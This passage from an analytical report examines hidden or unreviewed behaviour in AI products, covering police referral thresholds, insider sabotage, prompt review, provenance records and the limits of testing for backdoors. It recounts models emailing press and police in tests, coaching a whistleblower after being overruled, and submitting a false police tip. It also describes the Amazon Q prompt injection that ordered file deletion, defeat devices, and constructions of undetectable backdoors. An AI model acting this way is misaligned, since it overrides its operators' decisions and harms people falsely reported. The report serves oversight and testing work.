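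The detector worked, and some of the reviewers drew the right conclusion, but judging whether OpenAI set its threshold too high also requires knowing how many other accounts looked just as alarming and belonged to people who never hurt anyone. The law firm Edelson, which is critical of OpenAI, reports the company's reason for restraint in *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*: frequent referrals could distress young people if officers turned up unannounced. That harm is real, though small next to eight deaths, and how the two compare overall depends on how many false alarms there are for each true one.

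OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (April 2026) describes the process after these changes. Classifiers and other automated tools flag accounts or conversations. Trained staff then review them in context, including the user's earlier behaviour, and can dismiss the flag, ban the user or pass the case to a deeper investigation. If that investigation points to an imminent and credible risk to other people, OpenAI notifies the police. Users can appeal against bans.

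The policy does not provide for telling users that OpenAI has referred them. Referral is therefore covert in the sense used here, even though OpenAI inserted it openly and has published the rules. A warning could prompt a dangerous person to act sooner or destroy evidence, but without one, someone referred by mistake may first hear of it from a police officer.

OpenAI disclosed in October 2026 that it had made more than 200 referrals to police between July and September. As Rijo noted, it did not say how many led to arrests, how the figure compared with earlier quarters or how many conversations the referrals were drawn from. It has promised a safety report every six months from early 2027 but has not committed to publishing error rates. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 reports about child abuse to the US clearing house that collects them in the first half of 2026, roughly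 300 times as many per month as the police referrals.

To support its claim that referrals disrupt violent plots, OpenAI linked to news reports about two cases. In one, Brazilian police arrested a farmer accused of talking to ChatGPT for two months about killing his eight-year-old son and attacking the police. The authorities held him for 54 days, then released him with an electronic tag and an order to stay away from his son. According to Rijo, the farmer's lawyer denies his guilt and argues that OpenAI handed over only what he had typed, not ChatGPT's replies. The referral may well have protected a child, but an arrest doesn't prove that an alarm was right, and it is hard to judge a conversation from only one side of it.

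### Why most alarms can be false

Even a very accurate detector can produce mostly false alarms when what it looks for is rare. Suppose a chatbot service handles 100 million conversations, and 1,000 of them contain a real threat. (These numbers are invented.) The detector flags 99% of real threats (its sensitivity) and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless conversations (its false-positive rate).

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
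|---|---|---|---|
| Real threats | 990 | 10 | 1,000 |
| Harmless conversations | 99,999 | 99,899,001 | 99,999,000 |
| All conversations | 100,989 | 99,899,011 | 100,000,000 |

Just under 1% of the alarms are right (990 of 100,989). If the service sent every alarm straight to the police, it would report about a hundred harmless people for each dangerous one.

A more sensitive detector would hardly help, because even perfect sensitivity would add only ten true alarms to the 990. For half the alarms to be right, the false-positive rate would have to fall a hundredfold, to about one in 100,000. This is difficult because many harmless conversations resemble threats, for example when people write crime novels, rage about an ex-partner or ask about a shooting in the news.

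Human review can filter out many of the false alarms. If a reviewer needs five minutes per alarm, the 100,989 alarms take about 8,400 hours, or roughly four people working full time for a year. Suppose the reviewers are very good, recognising 90% of the real threats and correctly dismissing 99% of the false alarms. They would refer 891 dangerous people and 1,000 harmless ones, so more than half of the referrals would still be wrong. For nine in ten referrals to be right, the reviewers would have to dismiss 99.9% of the false alarms. Looser criteria, like those OpenAI adopted before its February letter, should catch more of the real threats, but reviewers will also refer more harmless people unless they get better at telling real threats from false alarms.

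A flag is much more likely to be right when its target is less rare or easier to recognise. OpenAI released a new classifier for child abuse images in November 2026. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026) reports that reviewers at one partner company, fal, confirmed 72% of the high-confidence flags as new abuse material, and that at another, invideo AI, one flagged case in four led to a ban. Counting only high-confidence flags raises the 72% figure. Abuse images are also easier to judge than threats, because reviewers can compare an image with a definition, while whether a threat is real depends on what its writer does next. OpenAI estimated that the new tool flags 48% fewer images than its old one while finding about as many abusive ones, so each flag is about twice as likely to be right, almost entirely because there are fewer false alarms.

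### Models that contact the authorities themselves

In May 2025, Anthropic reported in the system card for Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 that Opus 4 sometimes acted by itself in tests, without review. The testers put the model in invented situations where its users were doing something seriously wrong, gave it access to a command line, and told it in the system prompt to take initiative or act boldly. Under those conditions, it frequently took drastic steps, including locking users out of systems and emailing evidence to the press and law enforcement.

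Opus 4's reporting of criminals was emergent behaviour, not a rule that anyone at Anthropic had written. Testers brought it out by telling the model to act boldly and giving it the tools to do so. This should worry businesses that build on such models, because many of them write "take initiative" in a system prompt when they only want the assistant to stop asking questions. If the assistant then emailed a regulator, an investigator might reasonably but wrongly suspect that someone had planted a reporting rule.

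An article from the technology publisher O'Reilly notes that other researchers reproduced the behaviour in Claude and in other companies' models, but its author did not believe it had happened outside tests. That is some reassurance about how models behaved at the time, though few of them had the tools to contact anyone.

The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2026) reported in July on a subtler case from a later Anthropic study. In a simulation, Claude noticed that a new Anthropic model appeared to have failed a safety test before its launch. Claude told the leadership, but a fictional version of Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, reviewed the evidence and rejected the concern. Claude then helped an employee challenge what looked like a cover-up and coached her on how to blow the whistle. Anthropic called this clearly misaligned. The reported facts again point to emergent behaviour,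 because Anthropic had trained Claude to do the right thing in general, and Claude kept pursuing that after the person in charge had told it to stop. But Claude left the decision to report with a human, who could check the facts and weigh the risks, and that check would have been lost if Claude had emailed a regulator itself.

Slavkovik and van der Torre (2026) argue in *Whistleblowing and the machine* that machines should be able to blow the whistle. They say that societies already value whistleblowing as a form of justified rule-breaking, that machine versions should follow principles drawn from it, and that regulators should decide what machines may report and how to protect the people who build them. Testers could also check a model's behaviour against an agreed list of what it may report. But a model usually has much less information than a human whistleblower. It may see only one folder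 of documents, cannot ask a colleague to check, and may be reading a novel, a training exercise or evidence that somebody forged to trigger a report. Serious crimes are presumably rare among the documents an office assistant reads, so here too even a low error rate could make most reports false alarms, with no reviewers to dismiss them.

In July 2026, a model submitted a false tip through a police website for reasons unrelated to whistleblowing. Anthropic had set Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models, to invent example tasks on randomly selected webpages and carry them out. On 18 July, one of the pages was a Philadelphia police site that collects information about unsolved murders. Claude filled in the form and indicated that it might know something about one of the killings, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The tip was marked as spam in the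 site's records and never reached the police, who learned of it when Anthropic told them on 7 October. *Police Furious After an Anthropic AI Model Submitted a Bogus Tip* (Landymore, 2026) reported their complaint that nobody had informed them for months.

Nobody inserted a reporting behaviour here either. The model was practising on webpages and submitted a murder tip through a form on one of them. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists the incident under sensitive forms that Claude should not have submitted, alongside cases in which it got past paywalls and other restrictions. Anthropic attributes most of the behaviour in that report to what it calls persistence, where Claude can't complete a task as given and works around a restriction when it should stop. That seems a poor fit for the murder tip, since nothing in the published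 account suggests that the model was blocked. A simpler explanation is that the model could submit forms on real websites and couldn't reliably tell which ones mattered.

Anthropic judged that the cases it reported had minimal real-world impact. That is fair for the tip that was filtered as spam, but if the filter had missed it, a detective might have spent days on it or called a grieving family.

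### What to test before release

A developer should first measure false positives in the finished product, with its classifiers switched on, because the Opus 5 result shows how much a test of the model alone can miss. The test conversations should include many harmless ones that look harmful, such as crime fiction, angry venting and questions about attacks in the news, and the developer should break the results down by type of user. If a detector raises no false alarms in 3,000 harmless conversations, the developer can be about 95% confident that its true false-alarm rate is below 0.1%. In the invented example, 99% of the alarms were false at that rate. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below one in 100,000, the developer would need about 300,000 harmless conversations with no false alarms.

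Reviewers need testing too. When only one alarm in a hundred is real, people soon expect the next one to be false. A company can add test conversations to the queue, for which the correct decision is already known, and count both the threats that reviewers dismiss and the harmless people they escalate. It should also test whoever can overrule the reviewers, since people above them at OpenAI made the decision about the Tumbler Ridge account.

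A developer can check whether users receive proper notice by asking people who have just run into the feature what happened and why. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) give only general notice that the company monitors use and that people who break the rules can lose access. OpenAI's new ChatGPT warnings about child abuse material give better notice. They interrupt the conversation, explain the consequences and pause the user's access for 24 hours. But OpenAI also removes the flagged conversation, which could leave a wrongly accused user without a record of what they wrote. Where immediate notice might be dangerous, as with police referrals, a company could tell people once the police confirm that it is safe.

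An appeal helps only if it can undo the harm in time. A user can get around a wrongly ended chat in seconds, and the company can restore a banned account, but nobody can undo 54 days in custody. The developer should therefore require more evidence and more review before taking a step it cannot reverse. Before launch, it should also test its appeal process with some deliberately wrongful bans, and measure how many of them its staff overturn and how long that takes.

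For models that act through tools, technical limits are more dependable than instructions. Fortune also describes a test in which Claude submitted forms to a government website when it should have stopped just before submission. A developer can block outgoing email and form submissions by default and allow each one only when a person approves it. Testers can check these limits by putting the model in situations like the Opus 4 scenarios, with apparent crimes, an instruction to be bold and a police form that looks live, and seeing whether it manages to send anything. They should run these trials on copies of websites. Fortune reports that Anthropic is changing its training to make such misbehaviour less likely, and the same trials would show whether the change works.

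## Sabotage by software insiders, and review of prompts and code

Programmers with a grudge have sabotaged ordinary software for many years. Prosecutors and security companies have documented some of these cases in far more detail than xAI gave about the unauthorised edits to Grok. The cases are useful evidence of what spiteful insiders do and which checks they get past, but they over-represent clumsy saboteurs, because most of the known ones broke something that people noticed.

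### A kill switch for one employee

Davis Lu joined the industrial company Eaton as a software developer in 2007. After a 2018 reorganisation cut his responsibilities and his access to the company's systems, he began to sabotage them. According to the US Department of Justice's *Chinese National Who Deployed "Kill Switch" Code on Employer's Network*, he wrote code that crashed servers by endlessly starting new tasks. He also deleted colleagues' profile files and built a kill switch that would lock out every user if his account in the company directory stopped working. He named the kill switch "IsDLEnabledinAD", for "Is Davis Lu enabled in Active Directory".

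The kill switch activated on 9 September 2019, when Eaton put Lu on leave or dismissed him (the official accounts differ), and locked out thousands of users worldwide. A jury convicted Lu in March 2025, and a judge sentenced him to four years in prison that August.

Eaton found the kill switch while investigating the cruder sabotage, which had crashed its servers. Belanger (2025), in *Developer gets 4 years for activating network “kill switch”*, reports from a court filing that the company traced the crashes to a computer using Lu's user ID, which led to a server holding the rest of his code. Cluley (2025), in *Man found guilty of planting infinite loop logic bomb on ex-employer's system*, adds that this was a development server in Kentucky that only Lu could access, and that his account had run the code on Eaton's live systems. These details suggest that Eaton had no control to stop one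 person from writing code where no colleague would see it and then running it on live systems without anyone else's approval.

Testing would probably not have caught the kill switch, because it was triggered by Lu's departure and would have done nothing while he still worked at Eaton. Reading the code would have exposed it at once, partly because he had named it after himself. He called other programs "Hakai" and "HunShui", which prosecutors translated as "destruction" and "lethargy". A more careful saboteur would have chosen less revealing names and avoided causing the crashes, which started five weeks before the lockout and gave Eaton something to investigate.

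### Maintainers who turn on their users

Most software companies build on free packages that outsiders maintain, and an update can reach thousands of products without anyone at those companies reading it. In January 2022 Marak Squires used such updates to sabotage two of his own popular JavaScript packages. He emptied faker, which generates made-up data for testing, and put an infinite loop into colors, which prints coloured text. Sonatype's *npm Libraries 'colors' and 'faker' Sabotaged in Protest by Their Maintainer* traces his grievance to a post from November 2020, in which he refused to keep supporting big companies for free and suggested they pay him a six-figure salary.

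Users found out immediately, because their programs froze and filled the screen with gibberish. Many assumed at first that an outsider had hijacked the packages. By the next day, one broken version had 95,397 downloads, according to *Open source maintainer pulls the plug on npm packages colors and faker* (Ben Josef, 2022). The check on upgrades had failed. A project that listed colors as "^1.4.0" would accept newer compatible versions automatically, while one that listed "1.4.0" would stay on the version its developers had already tried. Ben Josef advised everyone to switch to listing exact versions.

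A few weeks later, maintainers of the hundred most popular packages on npm, the package distribution service, had to start using two-factor login, according to CNCF TAG Security's *npm Libraries ‘colors’ and ‘faker’ Sabotaged in Protest by their Maintainer*. Two-factor login is a sensible defence against hijackers, but it would not have stopped Squires, who used his own account.

Brandon Nozaki Miller's sabotage of another package, node-ipc, is closer to a hidden rule in an AI product because it targeted certain users. In March 2022, after Russia invaded Ukraine, Miller released a version that looked up each user's location and overwrote files with a heart emoji if the user was in Russia or Belarus. The package's documentation did not mention this, and Miller encoded the country names so that someone skimming the code would see only strings of letters.

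The code also contained a random element. Snyk's *Alert* (2022) reproduces it, and the arithmetic implies that the destructive part ran only 37.5% of the time. A tester in Moscow who loaded the package once would have had a five-in-eight chance of missing it, and a tester in London would have seen nothing however many times they loaded it.

Somebody read the code and reported it on GitHub, and Miller removed the destructive part about fifteen hours after releasing it. A week later he added a milder protest to an older version that many products relied on, leaving a message on people's desktops. It reached users of the Unity game engine and of Vue.js, a popular toolkit for building websites, until both projects released fixes. Many of those affected had never chosen node-ipc, but had installed software that depended on another package that included it. Companies that build on somebody else's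 model are in a similar position, except that they can't read an update to its weights as somebody read Miller's code.

### Sabotage of model training

In one known case involving AI training, in August 2024, ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, dismissed an intern who had "maliciously interfered" with the training of models for a research project. The company confirmed this only in October, after rumours had spread on Chinese social media. In a statement quoted by Futurism, it said the interference had not affected its commercial products or its large models. It also called reports of the damage exaggerated. One of these, described in Computing's *ByteDance fires intern for sabotage of AI project*, was a claim that 8,000 GPUs, the processors used for training, were disrupted. Another report, *The company that owns TikTok just fired an intern who ‘maliciously interfered’* (Rogelberg, 2024), gives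 a $10 million loss in its headline.

The intern was reportedly angry about how ByteDance allocated resources for AI projects, and accessed the company's model infrastructure without authorisation. Cybersecurity Help's *ByteDance fires intern for allegedly sabotaging internal AI model* also cites a report in the Chinese outlet Jiemian that ByteDance's machine-learning systems team had trouble finding the source of the disruption. If so, access control failed, and the records of who had changed what were not good enough to identify the culprit quickly. An internal investigation eventually identified the intern. This account rests on a company statement and unnamed sources, so it is much weaker evidence than the Lu case.

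The intern delayed colleagues' work but, as far as anyone has reported, did not change how a finished model treated its users. Someone who can disrupt a training run may also be able to alter its data, however, and the run would then finish normally, with no delay to prompt an investigation.

### Volkswagen's approved deception

Volkswagen's emissions cheating is a clear example of a company deliberately hiding a behaviour. In 2006 its engineers began designing a diesel engine for the American market, but they could not meet the new limits on nitrogen oxides with a car that would attract enough buyers. They wrote software that recognised the official test from its published driving pattern and turned the emissions controls fully on. On the road the software turned the controls down, and the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount. About 590,000 cars were involved, according to the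 US Department of Justice's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion*.

The people at Volkswagen who approved the software wanted it, so requiring a second signature would not have stopped it. Prosecutors alleged that engineers disagreed about the project at a meeting and that the head of engine development let it go ahead. In the plea agreement published by the US Department of Justice, the company admitted that supervisors just below its management board had known about the software and concealed it.

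Certification by the US Environmental Protection Agency should have worked as a check. Manufacturers had to describe and justify every device that could change how the emissions controls operated. But the agency relied on the company to list those devices truthfully, and the company knew exactly what the test would be.

The labels in the code would not have helped a reviewer either. In 2014 Volkswagen engineers made the software better at recognising a test, partly by checking the angle of the steering wheel, and released it as an update that would supposedly improve durability and emissions. As *Probabilistic genotyping code review and testing* (2022) recounts, researchers who later obtained the code found that the part that detected a test was named "acoustic condition", which suggests something to do with noise.

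Researchers at West Virginia University exposed the cheating by measuring emissions from cars on the road, in conditions the software hadn't been programmed to recognise as a test. They published their results in March 2014. The unexplained difference between test and road emissions was enough to start an investigation, but it didn't prove intent, and Volkswagen employees took advantage of this by offering regulators innocent technical explanations for more than 18 months afterwards.

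Testers do not always need to test on the open road. *Doping Tests for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) describes a vehicle driven on two slight variations of the official European test. One stayed within 14 km/h of the official speeds and produced 3.24 times as much nitrogen oxide as the official test. The other stayed within 15 km/h and changed the result by only about 24 milligrams per kilometre, well within the permitted margin. A tester who had tried only the second would have passed the vehicle, so it is worth varying a test in several ways.

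*Defeat Devices in AI Systems* (Ferrara, 2026) applies the idea to AI models. Its definition has three parts: something that distinguishes tests from ordinary use, a concealed change in behaviour that depends on that distinction, and a better test score as a result. A safety filter that refuses openly falls outside the definition because it hides nothing. A system prompt rule written out of spite can be simpler, because it doesn't have to detect tests if testers never thought to include its trigger.

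### The Amazon Q prompt

In July 2025 Amazon shipped a harmful prompt that an outsider had written in an extension that runs its coding assistant, Amazon Q, inside the code editor VS Code. Someone claiming responsibility told the news site 404 Media that they had proposed a change to the extension's public code on 13 July and received "admin credentials on a silver platter", according to SC Media's *Amazon Q extension for VS Code reportedly injected with ‘wiper’ prompt* (2025).

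Amazon's cloud division, AWS, reports in *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025) that its build system contained an access token, a sort of password for software, with wider permissions than it should have had. The intruder used the token to put code into the repository, and the next release automatically included it. According to AWSInsider's *Formatting Flaw Foils Attempted Prompt Injection on Amazon Q* (2025), the code contained a prompt that instructed the assistant to delete local files and cloud resources and described the deletion as cleaning.

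Amazon published the release on 17 July and learned of the problem on 23 July, when security researchers reported it. It released a clean version the next day, according to mbgsec's *Amazon AI coding agent hacked to inject data wiping commands* (2025). People had installed the extension more than 964,000 times over its lifetime, though not all of them would have had this version. AWS found that a syntax error had stopped the malicious code from running.

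The second failure, after the token, was that nobody had to read a change between its arrival in the repository and its release to customers. A reviewer would surely have stopped a prompt about deleting people's files, but this one was in public code for six days after release before Amazon heard about it. An instruction to be slightly less helpful to certain users could have stayed there much longer.

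### Reviewing a system prompt

Software companies already have a routine for reviewing code, and most of it also works for prompts. The parcel company from the earlier examples would start by putting all text that can reach the model under version control, including tool descriptions and any sentences the software adds for particular customers. It would also remove the admin page where staff can edit the live prompt, since they could use it to bypass the rest of the procedure without leaving a record.

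Whoever proposes a change then writes down what it should do, which customers it affects and what prompted it. A saboteur can lie about these things, as Volkswagen did about its 2014 update. But the reviewer can still test the change against the written statement, and a false reason is good evidence in any disciplinary hearing.

A second person should approve the exact wording of each prompt change. The software should enforce this for everyone, including administrators, and cancel the approval if the author edits the text afterwards. Someone bypassed xAI's review process in May 2025. For changes that give some customers less than others, the second person should not report to the same manager as the author. This would not stop employees from colluding, as they did at Volkswagen, but more people would have to agree to the deception.

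Before release, the company runs the same conversations with the old prompt and the new one and compares the answers. It needs to run each conversation several times, and it should repeat the tests when the supplier updates the model, since a sentence in the prompt that had no effect on the old model may affect the new one.

The next step is to prove that the assistant is using the approved text. When the reviewer approves a prompt, the system computes its checksum, a short code that changes if the text changes. The server computes the checksum again from the text it is about to send to the model, and raises an alarm if the result isn't on the list of approved checksums. If a prompt includes the customer's name or today's date, its checksum will change whenever those details do, so the server should check only the fixed part and record what it inserted.

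Emergency edits need a separate rule, because if the assistant starts telling customers at 3 a.m. that they can send fireworks by post, someone has to be able to stop it without waiting for a meeting. The safest emergency edit is to restore an earlier prompt that has already passed review. Any new wording should need approval from two people on duty and expire after, say, 24 hours unless it passes the normal review.

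Finally, the company keeps logs of every edit, approval and test result, and of which prompt produced each answer. These logs should be stored where the people who edit prompts cannot delete them. On the day Eaton asked for Lu's laptop, Lu deleted encrypted data from it, and investigators had to rely partly on records he couldn't reach.

### What a reviewer sees and what a test adds

Suppose an employee of the parcel company is fed up with customers who post bad reviews and wants them to go without their refunds. The prompt already contains this line: "When a parcel is lost, explain how to claim a refund and give the link to the form." The employee proposes a sentence to follow it:

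> If the customer is already pursuing the matter through other channels, give tracking information only, so as not to prejudice the outcome.

The stated reason is "Avoid conflicting advice in disputed cases." The sentence looks like something from the legal department, and a busy reviewer would probably approve it. A careful reviewer would ask what "other channels" means and why a customer in a dispute should not hear about the refund form. The employee could answer that the phrase means lawsuits, but the reviewer could not tell from the text how the model will interpret it.

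A behavioural test can find out. The tester takes 200 past conversations about lost parcels and makes two copies of each, adding one harmless sentence to the first copy and a mention of a review to the second. Both copies go through both prompts, and the tester counts how many replies include the refund form. The results might look like this (the numbers are invented):

| Sentence added to the customer's message | Approved prompt | Proposed prompt |
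|---|---|---|
| "I have also asked my neighbours." | 194 of 200 | 195 of 200 |
| "I have also posted a review." | 193 of 200 | 31 of 200 |

The neighbours rule out the possibility that any extra sentence distracts the model from the form, and the approved prompt rules out a habit that the model already had. The drop of about 80 percentage points appears only with the new sentence and only for customers who mention a review.

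An ordinary before-and-after test would probably have missed this. If 2% of customers mention a review or a complaint, a random sample of 200 conversations would include about four such customers, and the new prompt would keep roughly three of them from getting the form. About six replies in 200 leave the form out anyway, so three more would look like chance.

The tester knew to try a review because the proposed sentence contains a condition that reviews might meet. A reader can tell from the sentence that some customers will be treated differently, but finding out which ones, and how differently, takes testing. Tests of any new sentence with an "if" in it must therefore include conversations that clearly meet the condition, some that nearly meet it and some that don't. The near misses are the most informative, for much the same reason as the small variations on the driving test.

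None of this proves that the employee meant to punish anyone, and they may have been thinking of lawsuits. The reviewer doesn't have to decide what the motive was. They can ask for the sentence to name legal proceedings, then run the test again. If customers who post reviews now get the form, the problem is gone.

### How developers handle prompts in practice

Few projects seem to work this way. *Prompting in the Wild* (Tafreshipour, Almeida and colleagues, 2024) traced 1,262 prompt changes in 243 open-source GitHub projects, each with at least ten contributors and six months of active development. Of 931 commit messages, only 204 (21.9%) mentioned that a prompt had changed. Most of those were similar to "Update prompts", and only 62 (under 7% of the total) gave any specifics.

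The researchers used a language model to pick out the relevant messages, so the figures are slightly uncertain. Companies that sell AI products may also keep better records than open-source projects. But the gap is so large that better counting is unlikely to close it.

The study also suggests that a punitive line would look like an ordinary prompt change if it were added alongside other work and described as "improve prompts". Developers edited what the researchers call "considerations", meaning specific instructions or constraints on how the model does its task, far more often than any other part of a prompt. From their figures, newly added considerations made up about a fifth of all changes. About 60% of the edits that touched a prompt were part of work on a new feature, though the automatic method behind that figure is not very accurate.

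Testing was even rarer. The researchers looked for projects where they could run the old and new prompts and compare the results. They found suitable tests or example inputs in seven of 101 candidates.

Companies could have an AI model do some of the reviewing, and the same study offers a little evidence of how well that might work. Tafreshipour and colleagues had a model look for edits that made a prompt contradict itself, such as one that left a prompt asking for code in chunks of 150 lines but ending with a request for the next 400. The model flagged 205 edits, but two of the researchers confirmed only 15, so about 93% of the flags were false alarms. Reading 205 edits is still much less work than reading 1,262, and today's models would probably do better. However, the researchers checked only the flagged edits, so nobody knows how many contradictions the model missed. Malice should also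 be harder to spot than contradiction, since both halves of a contradiction appear in the prompt.

That experiment does not measure how well human or AI reviewers catch deliberate sabotage, but a company can measure this itself. It can plant test cases, as it would for staff who review flagged conversations, and block the harmful prompts from going live. It should start with subtle cases, like the sentence about other channels, because an order to delete files is easy to catch. A small test gives only a rough estimate. If reviewers stop 18 of 20 planted changes, the true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 68% to 99%.

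### What a review of the text misses

A published or archived prompt may not include everything the model receives. Tafreshipour and colleagues found that programs often assemble a prompt from separate pieces when they call the model, and that some pieces come from databases or from the user. The researchers struggled to reconstruct complete prompts even though they had all the code. The parcel company could publish its template in good faith and still leave out the sentence that its software adds for customers with a note on their account. An auditor should therefore ask for the full text that the model received in a sample of real conversations.

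The rule about reviews might also be outside the prompt. The company can extend the same procedure to classifier thresholds, the rules for switching models and the settings for serving-time interventions, most of which are short files that a second person can read. A steering vector is harder to review because it is only a long list of numbers, but a reviewer can require an explanation of why it is there and tests with and without it. If a behaviour is in the model's weights, there is no text to review.

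Review does not prevent a restriction that the company wants, such as the original hidden limits on Claude Fable 5, though it might put a reviewer's objection on record.

### Signatures and provenance records

Checking a model file's digital signature is the counterpart of checking the live prompt. The developer computes a checksum of the weights and signs it with a private key, a secret number that only its release system holds. Anyone with the matching public key can then confirm that this exact file came from the holder of the private key. A bare checksum on a download page is weaker, because an intruder who can replace the file may be able to replace the checksum too.

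A valid signature shows where a file came from and that nobody has changed it since it was signed, but it is no evidence that the contents are safe. Amazon itself released the tampered version of Amazon Q, so a signature added at release would have been valid. Squires and Miller could also have signed their sabotaged packages. Signing protects against somebody swapping the file between the developer and the customer, which did not happen in any of these cases.

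A provenance record is a signed list of what went into a model: the checksum of each dataset, the version of the training code, the settings, the checkpoint that training started from, and who launched and approved the run. It ends with the checksum of the finished weights. The record for the next stage of training begins with that checksum, so an investigator can trace the model from the first stage to the file in use. The training system should write these records automatically, because a saboteur who fills one in by hand can leave something out.

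Suppose the parcel company approves a set of 40,000 conversations for fine-tuning, and an employee then adds 300 in which customers who swear get curt answers and no refund form. The dataset's checksum in the provenance record will no longer match the approved one, and the company can stop the release. If the employee added the 300 before approval, the checksums will match. But when customers complain, investigators can still use the record to see which data to search and who submitted it. Without it, they might spend weeks working out which of several versions the company had used.

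The chain breaks easily. Companies often compress a model to make it cheaper to run, which changes its checksum, so the compressed file needs its own entry. Any small set of supplementary weights that the server loads for certain requests needs one too. Otherwise the behaviour can come from an addition that nobody listed, even if the main file is properly recorded.

A complete record would also show whether the model that people tested is the one they later use. In April 2025 Meta entered a model called "Llama-4 Maverick Experimental" on LMArena, a leaderboard where people compare chatbots, and it briefly ranked second. Ferrara recounts that the Llama 4 Maverick that Meta released to the public was a different model. LMArena said that Meta had not interpreted its policy as it expected, and LMArena then changed its rules. If Meta had been required to publish a checksum of the model it entered,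 anyone could have checked it against the public weights. When a model is available only through an API, people have no file to check and must take the company's checksum on trust.

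## What theory says can and cannot be detected

Signatures and edit histories can show who approved a model, but an auditor still has to find out how it behaves, most obviously by sending it requests and reading the answers. How well this works depends mostly on how often the self-protective behaviour occurs and whether the auditor would recognise it.

### How many tests it takes

If a behaviour affects a fraction p of requests, n independent, randomly chosen requests will all miss it with probability (1 − p)^n. For small p this is close to e^(−pn), which drops to 5% when pn reaches about 3. A tester who wants a 95% chance of seeing the behaviour at least once therefore needs about 3/p requests.

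The calculation also works in reverse. After n tests without an occurrence, the tester can be 95% confident that the true rate is below 3/n. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this rule to surgeons, who might otherwise infer from a series of operations without a disaster that there was no risk.

| Share of requests affected | Tests for a 95% chance of one occurrence | Tests if the tester recognises only one occurrence in five |
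|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | about 1,500 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | about 15,000 |
| 0.03% | 9,985 | about 50,000 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | about 150,000 |

The 0.03% row is Anthropic's estimate for the hidden limits it first put on Claude Fable 5. Public test sets are far too small to detect behaviour that rare reliably. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) works through the example of AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 adversarial prompts. A clean run on all 520 shows only that the behaviour's rate is below 0.57%. The test would miss a behaviour with a rate of 0.03% about 86% of the time.

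Many test sets also contain fewer independent tests than prompts, because their makers write variations on a few templates. Kaur gives the standard correction, which divides the number of prompts by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of prompts per template and ρ is the correlation between results for prompts from the same template. With 25 prompts per template and a correlation of 0.1, 10,000 prompts are equivalent to about 2,900 independent ones.

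The last column of the table is more worrying for self-protective behaviour, because a weakened answer is much harder to recognise than a refusal. Using another AI model as the judge reduces human labelling but requires more sessions. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) tried this on recorded sessions of coding agents. The goal was to certify that the next session had less than a 10% chance of showing a kind of failure not yet seen. With perfect labels, this took 3,045 sessions on average. With an AI judge and human checks on a sample, it took only 896 human labels but 8,943 sessions. Some human checks were still necessary, because a judge that always overlooks one kind of failure would make the tested model look safer than it is.

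### Triggers that no tester types

All of these numbers depend on the test requests resembling real ones. Suppose a model gives worse answers whenever a message mentions a certain small company. The behaviour may affect nearly every request from that company's staff and none of the tester's. In that case p is zero for the tester, who is certain to miss the behaviour however large n gets. As Kaur points out, a clean result puts no limit on the rate in real use unless the tester has grounds for linking the two sets of requests.

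A trigger can also be something nobody types by accident, such as a random string of twelve lowercase letters. There are about 95 quadrillion such strings, so a tester trying random ones at a million a second would need about 9,000 years for a 95% chance of hitting the right one. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) notes that for outputs this rare, random tests almost always find nothing, so they cannot distinguish a probability of one in 10 billion from one 10 billion times smaller. Searching for inputs likely to cause a given output is more efficient than guessing, but according to *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026), it often finds no such inputs for the rarest outputs.

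A good guess about the trigger is more useful than a large number of tests. If the Fable limits affected 30% of an AI laboratory's requests, nine similar requests would have been enough for a 95% chance of triggering them, though the tester would still have had to recognise the result. Kaur offers a way to calculate how much a more skilled investigation should change the odds of a hidden behaviour. Suppose, for illustration, that an auditor's procedure flags 90% of the models that have a hidden behaviour and 10% of those that don't. If it doesn't flag a model, the odds that the model has the behaviour fall ninefold. An auditor can only measure the 90% rate by trying the procedure on models known to have such a behaviour.

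### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, no test, however clever, can find every backdoor. They imagine a bank that hires a company to train a model for approving loans. The company delivers an accurate model but keeps a secret key that lets it get any application approved by changing a few details, such as the last digits of the amount. The bank tests the model on past applications and finds nothing wrong.

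A backdoor is "undetectable", in the exact sense used here, if no efficient program can do meaningfully better than guessing at random whether the model the bank received came from the honest training procedure or the tampered one. A program is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem, which rules out trying every possible key. The definition has a black-box version and a white-box version. In the white-box version, the program gets the training data as well as the weights.

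The black-box theorem covers any classifier, meaning a model that sorts inputs into categories. It assumes that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Cryptographers can use these to build digital signatures, and in the proof, only inputs with a valid signature made with the company's secret key trigger the hidden behaviour. A tester who found an input on which the tampered and honest models disagreed would have forged a signature, so finding such an input is infeasible if forgery is. Someone who could read the model might notice that it checks for signatures, but still could not trigger the behaviour.

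The white-box theorem gives a much stronger guarantee for far fewer models. It covers two types of simple network with one hidden layer, in which the first set of weights is random. The company follows the agreed training procedure on the agreed data, but replaces the random numbers with ones that contain a faint pattern. A program would have to solve a problem that cryptographers or statisticians believe to be intractable to distinguish these from truly random numbers. For one of the networks, this problem concerns lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) and also underlies newer forms of encryption.

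This theorem does not cover large language models, because they have many layers and training changes their weights a great deal. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) calls the restriction to single-layer networks with a known random distribution a major limit of the 2022 work. In *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) add that the lattice-based backdoor gives its owner no real advantage, because people without the key can find inputs that fool the model even better.

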